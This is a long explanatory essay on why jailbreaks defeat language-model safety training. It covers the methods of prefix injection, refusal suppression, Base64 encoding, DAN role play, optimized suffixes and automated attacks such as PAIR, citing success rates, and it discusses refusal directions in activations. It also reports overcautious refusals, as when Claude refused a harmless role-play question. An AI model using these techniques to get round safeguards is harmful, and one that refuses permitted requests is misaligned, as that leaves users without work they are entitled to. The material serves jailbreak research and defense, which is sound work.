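# What collections of jailbreaks reveal about why safety training fails

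## What a jailbreak is and how models learn to refuse

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a change to a prompt, that makes a language model carry out a request its training taught it to refuse. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude will usually decline to explain how to vandalize a road sign, but some models will answer if a user puts the same question inside a role-playing game or writes it in an unusual encoding. Users began sharing such prompts on social media soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Researchers have since collected thousands of them and written programs that produce more.

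The collections leave open why the prompts work. They may all exploit the same weakness, which a developer could hope to fix once. They may exploit a handful of weaknesses, or each prompt may exploit a different one, in which case developers would never finish fixing them. Telling these possibilities apart takes some knowledge of where refusal comes from.

### From predicting text to refusing requests

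A language model starts out as a network that predicts text. In pretraining, developers split a huge body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The Allen Institute for AI, which has published the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a further 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). At this point, a model continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind, and it has little tendency to decline anything.

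Instruction tuning comes next. Developers gather prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers token by token. For a prompt x and a target answer y₁ … yₙ, training lowers the quantity

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the part of the answer already written. (That last condition is easy to overlook, and some jailbreaks turn on it.)

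In its simplest form, safety training applies the same formula to harmful prompts, with refusals as the target answers. A small share of such examples can be enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the data and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The proportion is about the same in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3's Instruct models, where 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts are safety prompts, mixed in with others on subjects such as algebra and Python. So "safety training" refers to the purpose of the training, which need not be a separate stage. Nearly half of Olmo 3's safety prompts come from WildJailbreak, a set that includes jailbreaks, so the training data already cover many known attacks before anyone tests the finished model.

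After learning by imitation, a model trains on comparisons between answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual method. People or other AI systems rank alternative answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A shortcut called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. With either method, the comparisons can favor refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

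The stages are less strictly ordered than this suggests. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models whose pretraining ended with either ordinary web text or text about safety. After the same later training, the models trained on the safety text kept more of their refusals. Researchers at Anthropic report that training Claude on documents about its constitution, written to resemble pretraining text, improved its behavior, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

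After this training, certain prompts make the opening words of a refusal likely, and others don't. Nothing inside the model checks a request against a list of banned topics, although companies often place separate filters around a model. Training also teaches the model to answer, because a model that refuses everything is useless. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that guides the training of Anthropic's models, that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". The model therefore has to learn from examples which requests to refuse and which to answer, and the examples cover only some of the ways people can phrase a request.

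Rewording a question can change whether a model refuses it. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked the company's o3 model about igniting a fireworks compound. It answered in full when they used dry engineering language, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly. They attribute this to training that rewards a model for judging the intent behind a prompt, and they propose scoring the output instead. Their reward is r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer therefore scores zero however helpful it is, while a general answer without the dangerous details can still score well. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. As a result, newer models often do something between complying and refusing, which makes it harder to tell whether a jailbreak has worked.

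### Attacks and how researchers score them

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack by starting with a prompt P that asks for something the model's safety training taught it to avoid. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′, and the attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to the original P. The attacker wants to use an ability the model has, whereas most older work on fooling neural networks aimed to cause a mistake.

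An attack family is a group of jailbreaks built on the same idea. Examples include role play, encoding, and optimized suffixes, which are strings of text that a program finds by search and appends to the request. A tactic is a smaller, reusable element, such as a fictional frame or a demand about the format of the answer. Real prompts often combine several tactics, which makes them hard to count. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry consortium, assigns every attack to a single category by its dominant mechanism. This makes results comparable across releases but hides the combinations. The benchmark also separates attacks from hazards, the kinds of harm a request aims at, because any attack can be used with any hazard.

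The usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful answers under attack ÷ all answers scored under attack

The rate of unsafe answers under attack means little without a baseline. Maple and colleagues tested eight models and found that 18.65% of answers under attack were unsafe, compared with 11.08% of answers to the same requests stated plainly.

A judge, sometimes a person but more often another language model, also has to decide which answers are harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that judges use different definitions of success, so the same answer can pass one and fail another. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while others require a real attempt at the task or an answer that would serve the harmful purpose. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that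 attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data had a mean success rate of 96.0% when the judge matched keywords, and 2.7% when a language model applied a stricter rubric.

Even a careful judge makes errors. Maple and colleagues' judge passed 16.4% of the harmful answers in a human-labeled sample as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. Those rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, and the overall figure was 18.65%. The labeled sample presumably contained more hard cases. Comparing attacks under one judge is more reliable than comparing results across papers, though a judge may also err more on some attacks than on others.

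### Activations, directions and steering

Success rates show that an attack works. To find out how, researchers look at the numbers inside the model while it processes the prompt.

A model passes text through a sequence of layers, often a few dozen. At each layer, every token has a vector called its activation, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, and the result after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. The activations are the model's working state, and *VIAS* (2026) notes that editing them changes what the model does.

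A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one axis per number. If some property of the text, such as harmfulness, varies along an arrow in that space, researchers call the arrow a direction. They commonly find one by recording activations on two sets of prompts, averaging the activations for each set and subtracting one average from the other, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes.

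Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the direction runs along the first axis, and the natural dividing line is halfway between the averages, at 2. Someone then disguises a harmful request, and its activation is (1.2, 2.5). Only the first number counts along this direction, and 1.2 is below 2 and close to the harmless average, so the request would be classified as harmless.

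But the second number has jumped to 2.5, far from the average of 1 in both groups. The activation is still unusual, and the direction doesn't capture this because the two original sets did not differ on the second number. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, might detect it. If its training examples included disguised requests, it could use both numbers. The same thing happens in real models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes groups of activations that overlap heavily along the line between their averages but that a different linear classifier still separates fairly well.

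Neither a direction nor a probe proves that the model uses the information. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, warns that probes often find features with no causal role in the output. The remedy is steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction and α is the strength. In the toy model, adding half of (2, 0) moves the disguised request from (1.2, 2.5) to (2.2, 2.5), back over the dividing line. Whether the model now refuses shows whether the direction affects refusal or is only correlated with it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) bases its claim that one direction controls whether a chat model refuses on experiments like this.

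Researchers also compare attacks by the change each one makes. The disguise above moved a typical harmful request from (3, 1) to (1.2, 2.5), a change of (−1.8, 1.5). The average of such changes over many requests is the attack family's jailbreak vector. A second family might move the same request to (1.5, −1), a change of (−1.5, −2). The standard way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For these two changes it is about −0.05, so they are nearly perpendicular, yet both lower the first coordinate enough to move the request below the line at 2. Jailbreak vectors can therefore share this drop and still be dissimilar overall, especially in a space of thousands of dimensions, where they can differ in many other directions.

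### One cause, several causes or a list of tricks

The simplest explanation of jailbreaks is that they all work for the same reason. Several studies of activations tend toward this view, explaining attacks in general as making a request appear less harmful inside the model. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, object that different attacks may work by changing different things, and that an attack that succeeds for requests about violence may fail for requests about hacking. On that view, even a single family of attacks may lack a single explanation. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and argued that jailbreaks are inherent to current training rather than isolated accidents, which is the remaining possible explanation.

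The three answers make different predictions.

| | New attacks | Activations | Defenses trained on known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared cause | They exploit the same weakness in new wording | All families make a common change, and reversing it restores refusal everywhere | They also stop families absent from the training data |
| Several causes | Most fit a known cause or combine known ones | Families fall into a few groups, and a reversal that works for one group fails for others | They carry over within a group and fail outside it |
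| Unrelated tricks | Known attacks give no help in predicting them | Each family makes its own change, with no more overlap than chance | They stop the attacks in the training data and little else |

Evidence for the first row is too easy to find. Every successful jailbreak ends with the model not refusing, so the activations just before the output must have something in common, however the jailbreak worked. A shared change counts as a shared cause only if it appears earlier than that and steering against it restores refusal.

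Defenses can also give misleading results, because a model may learn to reject anything that looks like a known jailbreak, even when the request inside is innocent. Maple and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason three of their eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Such a model would resist the attacks in its training data without being any better at recognizing harmful requests. To detect this, testers have to wrap harmless requests in the same attacks and see whether the model still answers.

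The better test for a general cause is to leave one family of attacks out of the training or analysis and use it only at the end. The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers group attacks into families. Training a defense on Base64 and testing it on Morse code is a weak test, because both encodings disguise the words of a request without changing its meaning. Leaving out every encoding at once is a harder test, and failure would be evidence against a single shared cause.

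## Two proposed causes: competing objectives and mismatched generalization

When Wei and colleagues studied jailbreaks in 2023, the prompts had been circulating online for some months, and companies were already training their models against the popular ones. By their account, no one had yet systematically analyzed why jailbreaks worked. They proposed two causes, both of which stem from how developers train models.

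The first proposed cause is competing objectives. Developers train a single model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt on which the first two goals conflict with refusal. The second proposed cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request written in a form that it never learned to refuse.

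### Competing objectives and the training formula

The simplest example of competing objectives is prefix injection, in which the user asks the model to begin its answer with cheerful agreement and then address the harmful request. Wei and colleagues explain that training rewards the model for following harmless instructions, and an instruction about the opening words looks harmless. They add that once the model has written those words, it is unlikely to refuse, because text that begins with eager agreement seldom turns into an apology.

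Refusal suppression relies more on instruction following. It gives the model style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. A model that follows these rules assigns less probability to the tokens that begin a refusal, so it starts to answer and then tends to continue. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern in existing user-written prompts. "DAN", a widely shared role play, combined dense instructions for playing a character with a demand that the output begin with the character's name.

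They locate the conflict in the training objective and point to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the quantity that its reinforcement learning maximizes:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_SFT is the same model after imitation learning, and z is a passage from the pretraining data. The β term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and π_SFT, which measures how far the model's probability distribution over answers has moved from where it started. This keeps the model from drifting into answers that merely exploit errors in the reward model. The γ term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Ouyang and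 colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard language tasks.

Only the reward can carry any information about harm. The other two terms pull the model back toward the way it wrote before. (Wei and colleagues describe the penalty as a distance from the base model. Ouyang and colleagues measured it from the model after imitation, though they report similar results on language benchmarks when they used GPT-3 itself.)

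A little algebra shows what this does to refusals. Leave out the γ term, and suppose that every refusal of a given prompt earns the same reward and every compliant answer earns a reward lower by Δ. The model that maximizes the objective then has these odds of refusing:

P(refuse) / P(comply) = [ P_SFT(refuse) / P_SFT(comply) ] × exp(Δ / β)

When Δ is 4β, the last factor is about 55. If the earlier model was as likely to refuse a plainly worded request as to comply with it, the trained model refuses 98% of the time. If a forced opening makes refusal a thousand times less likely than compliance under the earlier model, the trained model's odds of refusing fall to 0.055, so it refuses about 5% of the time. Getting back to 98% would take a reward gap of nearly 11β.

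The trade-off is real, but the formula doesn't imply that other objectives will outweigh safety. A developer can raise the reward for refusing or weaken the penalty. The formula also describes prompts that the model was optimized on, and most attacks never appeared in training. How far the effect of rewarding refusals carries over to unfamiliar prompts depends on generalization, so the two hypotheses overlap.

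InstructGPT is also an awkward example of safety training because Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training and let the model produce harmful text when a user asked for it. The conflict Wei and colleagues describe arises only when training rewards refusal, as it did for later models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, tested the argument by changing the objective. They blame the KL penalty because it keeps the model close to an earlier one that would still give harmful answers. In their version, they put a reminder about ethical standards before each harmful training prompt given to the earlier model. This makes the earlier model more likely to refuse, which raises the first factor in the equation for the odds. They applied the change to direct preference optimization and tested ten attacks plus the plain requests. The average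 attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 36.95% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 28.4% to 20.89% on 100 requests from another set, AdvBench. The model's score on a test of helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

The penalty therefore contributes something, but most of the successful attacks still worked after the repair. The gains also weren't where competing objectives would lead one to expect them. On HarmBench, an attack that tries to persuade the model by arguing with it lost less than two points, while an attack that appends an optimized suffix lost 5.5. One reminder in front of the prompt is a mild intervention, and a stronger one might do more.

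### Mismatched generalization

The standard example is Base64, a scheme that rewrites any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. It is common in web pages and software files, and large models learn it in pretraining well enough to follow instructions written in it. People who write safety examples have little reason to include it, so a model may understand an encoded request but have no learned tendency to refuse it.

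Wei and colleagues list many other gaps of this kind. An attacker can change the characters, as Morse code does, replace sensitive words with synonyms, split them into pieces, or translate the whole prompt. An attacker can also place a request among several unrelated ones, or ask for a response in the style of a website that appears in the pretraining data but not in the safety examples.

The mismatched generalization hypothesis holds that instruction following generalizes well beyond its training examples, but refusal generalizes less far. The claim about refusal was new, but the claim about instruction following had support before anyone applied it to jailbreaks. More than 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code.

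One way to test whether an attack works because of a gap in safety training is to add the missing examples and see whether the attack stops working. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) did this for an attack that asks how people used to do something. The experiment fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and mixed with ordinary conversations, then tested the model on 50 other requests. The defense worked, although the model also refused more harmless requests as the share of refusals in the data increased. This result is consistent with a gap in coverage but isn't decisive, because examples of refusal might also help against a forced opening, which Wei and colleagues attribute to competing objectives.

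### Thirty methods on three models

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. These methods include the unmodified request as a control and several deliberately weakened versions of attacks. The researchers wrote most of the attacks with the two hypotheses in mind and took four from a website where users voted on jailbreaks.

The main set had 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke bad behavior. Both companies had used such examples to improve their models, so the models should have handled these requests. A second set had 317 requests, generated by GPT-4, that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. The researchers didn't look at this set until they had collected the results.

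They labeled every answer by hand but did not score its quality. An answer counted as a success if it was harmful and on topic, as a failure if the model refused, and as unclear otherwise, for instance when the model misread an encoded request.

The weakened versions are the most informative because each removes only the element that is supposed to make the jailbreak work. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that succeeded.

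| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced compliant opening | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Forced neutral greeting | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Rules against refusing | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| The same rules inverted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Base64 request and Base64 answer | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Base64 request only | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Base64 answer only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
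| Unmodified request | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

With 32 requests, GPT-4's success rates of 0.22 and 0.06 for the two openings correspond to seven requests and two. Even if those two were among the seven, so that the versions differed on only five requests, chance would produce a split that lopsided about one time in sixteen. GPT-3.5 Turbo gives stronger support, with nine successes against one. The result for the rules against refusing holds on all three models, and it is the study's cleanest evidence that the content of an instruction, rather than the extra text around a request, weakens refusal.

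The Base64 results fit the mismatched generalization hypothesis less well, though they are meant to illustrate it. If the model fails to refuse because safety training never covered encoded requests, encoding the request should be enough. On GPT-4, this worked for three of 32 requests, compared with one when no attack was used. The attack became strong only when the answer was also in Base64. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the same effect as prefix injection, in which what the model has already written influences whether it refuses. In one of their transcripts, GPT-4 decoded a request about money laundering into plain English and then refused it. Having to answer in Base64 may make refusal less likely by keeping the model from writing the request in familiar English. If so, the best-known case of mismatched generalization also depends on how the reply begins.

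Attacks that combined several techniques did far better than those that used only one. The most successful against GPT-4 used a forced opening to the reply, rules against refusing, Base64, restrictions on style and a request for website content. It succeeded on 94% of the curated requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On the 317 new requests, it succeeded on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. At least one attack worked for every curated request on every model.

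### What Claude's resistance to role play meant

Three of the four role-play prompts from the voting site never succeeded on Claude v1.3, although two of those three succeeded on more than half of the requests with GPT-4. The text of the study reports a success rate of zero for role play on Claude, but its table shows 0.09 for the fourth prompt, which also forces a change of voice partway through the answer.

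Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. If that training is why Claude resisted role-play attacks, it worked, but it didn't help much against other attacks. The most effective combination of attacks on Claude succeeded on 84% of the curated requests. They concluded that training against particular attacks is not enough.

Claude appears to have learned to reject role-play itself. Under two of the role-play prompts, it failed a harmless control question whose answer was "unicorn", and according to the paper, it refused to answer. Refusing a harmless question because of the character it was asked to play doesn't show a better grasp of harm.

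The result is less informative about the two causes. Role play and forced openings both exploit competing objectives, and both failed or nearly failed on Claude. Rules against refusing also exploit competing objectives, but they worked on 16% of the requests. A demand for short words, which Wei and colleagues explain in the same way, worked on 25%. So Claude's resistance varied across attacks that supposedly share a cause. Outsiders also don't know what was in Claude's training data, so they can't tell which of the failed attacks Anthropic had trained Claude to resist.

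### Scale and safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues thought that bigger models would not fix either problem. If the conflict lies in the objective, a larger model trained on the same objective has the same conflict. They suggested that developers may have to bring human values into pretraining instead of adding them afterward. Scale could make mismatched generalization worse, because safety training would have to cover each new ability.

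Their evidence comes from comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. The smaller model could not follow the full Base64 attack, and 91% of its answers were unclear. The best combinations hardly worked on it because they contained Base64. GPT-4 could understand the encoding, which made it vulnerable to attacks that GPT-3.5 Turbo was too weak to read.

Role-play prompts, by contrast, became less effective. The most successful one's success rate fell from 0.97 on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.75 on GPT-4, and another's fell from 0.66 to zero. OpenAI had also changed the safety training between the two models, so neither trend isolates the effect of size. The comparison supports only the claim that growing ability can open new ways to jailbreak a model. The claim that competing objectives will persist at any scale rests instead on the argument about the formula.

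They conclude from this that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model being protected, a principle they call safety-capability parity. Their example is a filter that runs on a weaker model. If that model can't decode Base64, it can't recognize a harmful request or answer written in it. Human reviewers have the same trouble. The stronger model can even help with the attack. In one of their methods, GPT-4 picked out the sensitive words in a request so that the attacker could disguise them.

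Rao and Choudhury (2024), in *Jailbreak Paradox*, make a related formal argument that a weaker model cannot consistently detect whether a stronger one has been jailbroken. But a filter that misses some jailbreaks can still stop most of them. A filter can also block messages it can't read, though this would block some honest uses of Base64. Parity addresses only the failure to recognize harm. It would not fix a model that recognizes a harmful request but answers anyway because an instruction outweighed its training to refuse. Wei and colleagues say only that parity may be necessary.

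### How well the hypotheses explain the results

All of this evidence is behavioral. Wei and colleagues could send prompts to the models and read the answers, but they had no access to the weights or the training data. Mismatched generalization is a claim about what the safety data left out, and they had to guess at that from the models' answers. They describe their results as "indirect confirmation" and call for open replications and for work on the models' internals.

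Combined attacks are effective, which makes the two causes even harder to separate. An attack that uses a forced opening and an encoding might succeed because of either one, or because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Its success fits both hypotheses, so it is weak evidence of how much each one explains.

Another problem is that almost any successful jailbreak can be attributed to one cause or the other after the fact. Most jailbreaks are unusual prompts that contain instructions, so one can say either that the instructions compete with safety or that safety training didn't cover the prompt. Wei and colleagues treat restrictions on style as competing objectives and unusual output formats such as JSON as mismatched generalization, but one of their attacks is a style restriction that demands JSON. Later work has the same problem. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*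 (2026) attributes the failure of one defense both to a conflict with the model's tendency to produce coherent text and to learning that was limited to surface patterns.

Wei and colleagues' best reply is that they used the hypotheses to design new attacks. On requests they had not looked at beforehand, these attacks worked better than the most popular prompts in circulation. We wouldn't expect that if the hypotheses merely relabeled known tricks.

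This is a good reply, and it counts against the view that jailbreaks are unrelated accidents. But it shows that the hypotheses are useful for finding attacks, which is weaker evidence than showing that they correctly explain why the attacks work. Variations of several of the ingredients were already in public use. The hypotheses also could not predict that, with GPT-4, the full Base64 attack would succeed on 34% of requests and leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking symbols, on only 9%. The held-out set tested the same attacks on new requests, so it could not show whether the two causes cover attacks that nobody had thought of yet.

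An attack can also work for a reason its designer did not have in mind. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) proposes that some encoded requests succeed because decoding them uses so much of the model's limited computation that the model becomes worse at recognizing unsafe content. If so, adding encoded examples to the safety data would help less than it would if mismatched generalization were the cause.

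Another doubt is whether the jailbreaks counted as successful produced useful answers. Wei and colleagues remarked that the answers often seemed informative and accurate, but they did not measure this. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) did so in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, with a score that is zero for a refusal and otherwise the average of how specific and how convincing the answer is, on a scale from 0 to 1. (*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* later found this method to be among the strongest of the six it compared.) They ran 37 jailbreaks, some of them from Wei and colleagues, on 313 requests and three models. Most produced poor answers, and the scores were usually well below what the original papers had reported. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions, and the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's accuracy.

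Mismatched generalization assumes that the model's abilities extend to the disguised request while its refusals do not. Souly and colleagues noticed that responses lost quality especially with unusual encodings, so the abilities extend only partly. But picking the best jailbreak for each request still gave average scores between 0.95 and 0.99 on the three models, so an attacker who tries many jailbreaks can still succeed.

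The two terms became standard anyway. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a report on a model built for safety, groups its jailbreak tests under them, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) groups attacks the same way. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) goes further and tests mismatched generalization with compound attacks. Using the terms as labels adds no evidence that they name real causes.

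### A third cause

Wei and colleagues didn't test attacks with optimized suffixes, and the two causes they originally proposed explain such attacks poorly. The suffix is often gibberish and gives the model no instruction that could compete with safety. Mismatched generalization involves text that pretraining covers and safety training omits, but hardly anyone writes strings like these, so pretraining doesn't cover them either.

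In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) add a third cause, lack of robustness, to competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They start from a map of the training data. The largest region is everything in pretraining. This region contains two smaller, overlapping ones, the examples used to teach helpfulness and those used to teach the model what to reject.

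Each cause corresponds to a different region of the map. Competing objectives arise in the overlap, where an answer can be both helpful and harmful and training has to balance the two. Mismatched generalization arises in the parts of pretraining that neither set of examples covers. Lack of robustness arises in parts of the harmful region with too few examples to make refusal reliable. There, a small change to the input, such as a suffix, a typo or an altered image, can make the model comply. Researchers had known about this kind of fragility in image classifiers for years.

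A fourth category is mixed attacks, which combine at least two of the causes. Peláez-González and colleagues list ten sets of text attacks in it, including the one from Wei and colleagues. They consider mixed attacks the most persistent threat because a defense against one weakness leaves the others open. The map is also useful for models that process images. Developers can scrape images for pretraining from the web, but people have to produce much of the safety data by hand, so each new type of input is likely to widen the range of inputs that safety training doesn't cover.

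The taxonomy aims to sort attacks by why they succeed instead of how people write them. It is based on a reading of published attacks, with no experiment to check that the attacks in a category share a weakness, and some placements are hard to defend. For example, Wei and colleagues put an instruction to begin the reply with agreement under competing objectives. When the attacker writes that opening directly into the model's reply, Peláez-González and colleagues put the attack under mismatched generalization. Yet both explanations depend on the model continuing an answer that has already started.

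The taxonomy also treats automated attacks unevenly. PAIR, which has one language model rewrite a request repeatedly until another model answers it, falls under competing objectives. TAP, which explores rewrites in a branching search, falls under lack of robustness. The taxonomy subdivides that category by the attacker's access to the model and the readability of the text, which describe how someone made the prompt.

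The new cause and mismatched generalization also differ only in degree, since the safety data has too few examples of a certain kind in one case and none in the other. Telling them apart for a particular attack would require counting the relevant training examples, which only the developer could do for most commercial models.

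## Collecting attacks and sorting them into kinds

Wei and colleagues began with two hypotheses and wrote attacks to fit them. Other researchers have instead gathered as many jailbreaks as they could and looked for recurring ideas. If most jailbreaks use a small set of tactics, researchers should soon stop finding new tactics as the collection grows, but they should keep finding them if jailbreaks are unrelated tricks.

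### Mining tactics from chat logs

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities, searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for jailbreaks. Nobody had asked the users to attack the chatbots, so their prompts show what people try on their own.

The group started with every single-turn conversation in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt or the reply. Many of these prompts were undisguised harmful requests. To remove them, the group sent all the prompts to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 whose answers another model, Llama Guard, classified as harmful. Even a lightly trained model should refuse an undisguised harmful request, so the remaining prompts should contain a jailbreak.

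The researchers then read about 200 of the prompts themselves and defined 35 tactics. They gave this list to GPT-4, which went through the whole set. For each prompt, GPT-4 had to state the underlying request in plain words and name every tactic it found, whether or not it was on the list. It also had to quote the passage containing each tactic, explain why the label applied, and define any new tactic.

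This produced 105,438 tactics, or 6.26 per prompt, many of them repeated. To merge duplicates, the group turned each tactic's definition into a sentence embedding (a vector that represents the meaning of a text) and clustered the vectors with a similarity threshold of 0.75. They compared definitions instead of names because tactics with very different names often had the same definition. This left 5,688 clusters. The group considered some of these tactics new, including putting a content warning in front of the harmful material and hiding harm in humor.

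The figure of 5,688 depends on the threshold, since a looser one would merge more definitions. The overlap between the two logs is more informative. LMSYS-Chat-1M yielded 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903, which together exceed the combined total by 741. If the same merging rule produced all three counts, only about 741 clusters, or 13%, occurred in both logs. That is surprisingly few for two large groups of users. It could mean that jailbreaks are a long list of separate tricks, or that the threshold is too strict and often counts two descriptions of one idea as two clusters.

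GPT-4 also labeled tactics liberally, finding an average of 1.8 per prompt in a sample from HH-RLHF, an older safety dataset whose prompts the group considered not adversarial enough. Some of these "tactics" are probably just ways that people write. The group reports that the chat logs contain the richest set of tactics, but the logs also supplied far more prompts than any other source. The 666 user-written jailbreaks in a collection named after DAN produced 510 clusters, more per prompt than the logs did.

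To test whether the tactics could be reused, the group had a language model rewrite harmful requests using randomly chosen tactics. Against GPT-4, this worked on 79.9% of 159 requests. PAIR, which also rewrites requests with a language model, succeeded on 78.6%. The difference was larger when the group looked for several different successful attacks on the same request. With 30 tries per request, the mined tactics succeeded 60.1% of the time and PAIR 44.9%, averaged over goals of finding one to five different attacks. The tactics can therefore be recombined to produce working attacks as well as used to label them.

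Counting tactics is still a poor way to measure variety, because one long prompt, copied with small changes, can contain many of them. AutoDAN evolves variants of human-written jailbreaks, and its successful attacks on Vicuna, a chat model, were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.97. Yet they contained 36 clusters of tactics, compared with 27 for PAIR's much more varied attacks.

### What training on the mined tactics achieved

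The group used the tactics to build WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 prompts with answers. It has four parts: plain harmful requests, plain harmless ones that resemble them, jailbreaks that contain a harmful request, and prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for something harmless. The group fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different combinations of these parts. All figures in the table are percentages.

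| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | New WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | DAN-collection attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests in jailbreak form refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| All four parts | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |

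Training on plain prompts taught the model to refuse plain requests, but more than half of the disguised ones still worked. Mismatched generalization predicts this, since the model learned to refuse requests only in the form it had seen. The full training also did little harm to the model's general helpfulness. Its score rose from 5.84 to 6.29 on one test and fell from 75.9 to 74.6 on another.

The model trained only on harmful prompts scored best against new WildJailbreak attacks, but it refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. It seems to have learned to reject a style, as Claude v1.3 apparently did with role play. It also did worse against the DAN collection than the model trained on all four parts. A plausible reason is that training on harmless look-alikes makes style useless as a clue, so the model has to rely on the content of the request.

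The 1.7% is a weak test of generalization because the group made the test attacks the same way as the training attacks, from the same pool of tactics. The DAN collection comes from elsewhere, and 14% of its attacks still succeeded. Even that collection isn't a held-out attack family, since people who chat with bots had probably tried similar role plays. The experiment shows that training on a broad sample of known tactics protects a model well against those tactics, but not how the model would fare against a tactic that no one had mined.

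### Collections built to other designs

Single-turn logs contain no attacks that unfold over a conversation. Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a dataset that Scale AI released in 2024, fills some of this gap. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes it as one of the few public datasets that label the technique in each multi-turn attack. Its seven labels draw on the attackers' descriptions of their own strategies. These descriptions are better evidence of what an attacker was trying to do than GPT-4's interpretation of a finished prompt, though attackers can be wrong about why a jailbreak worked.

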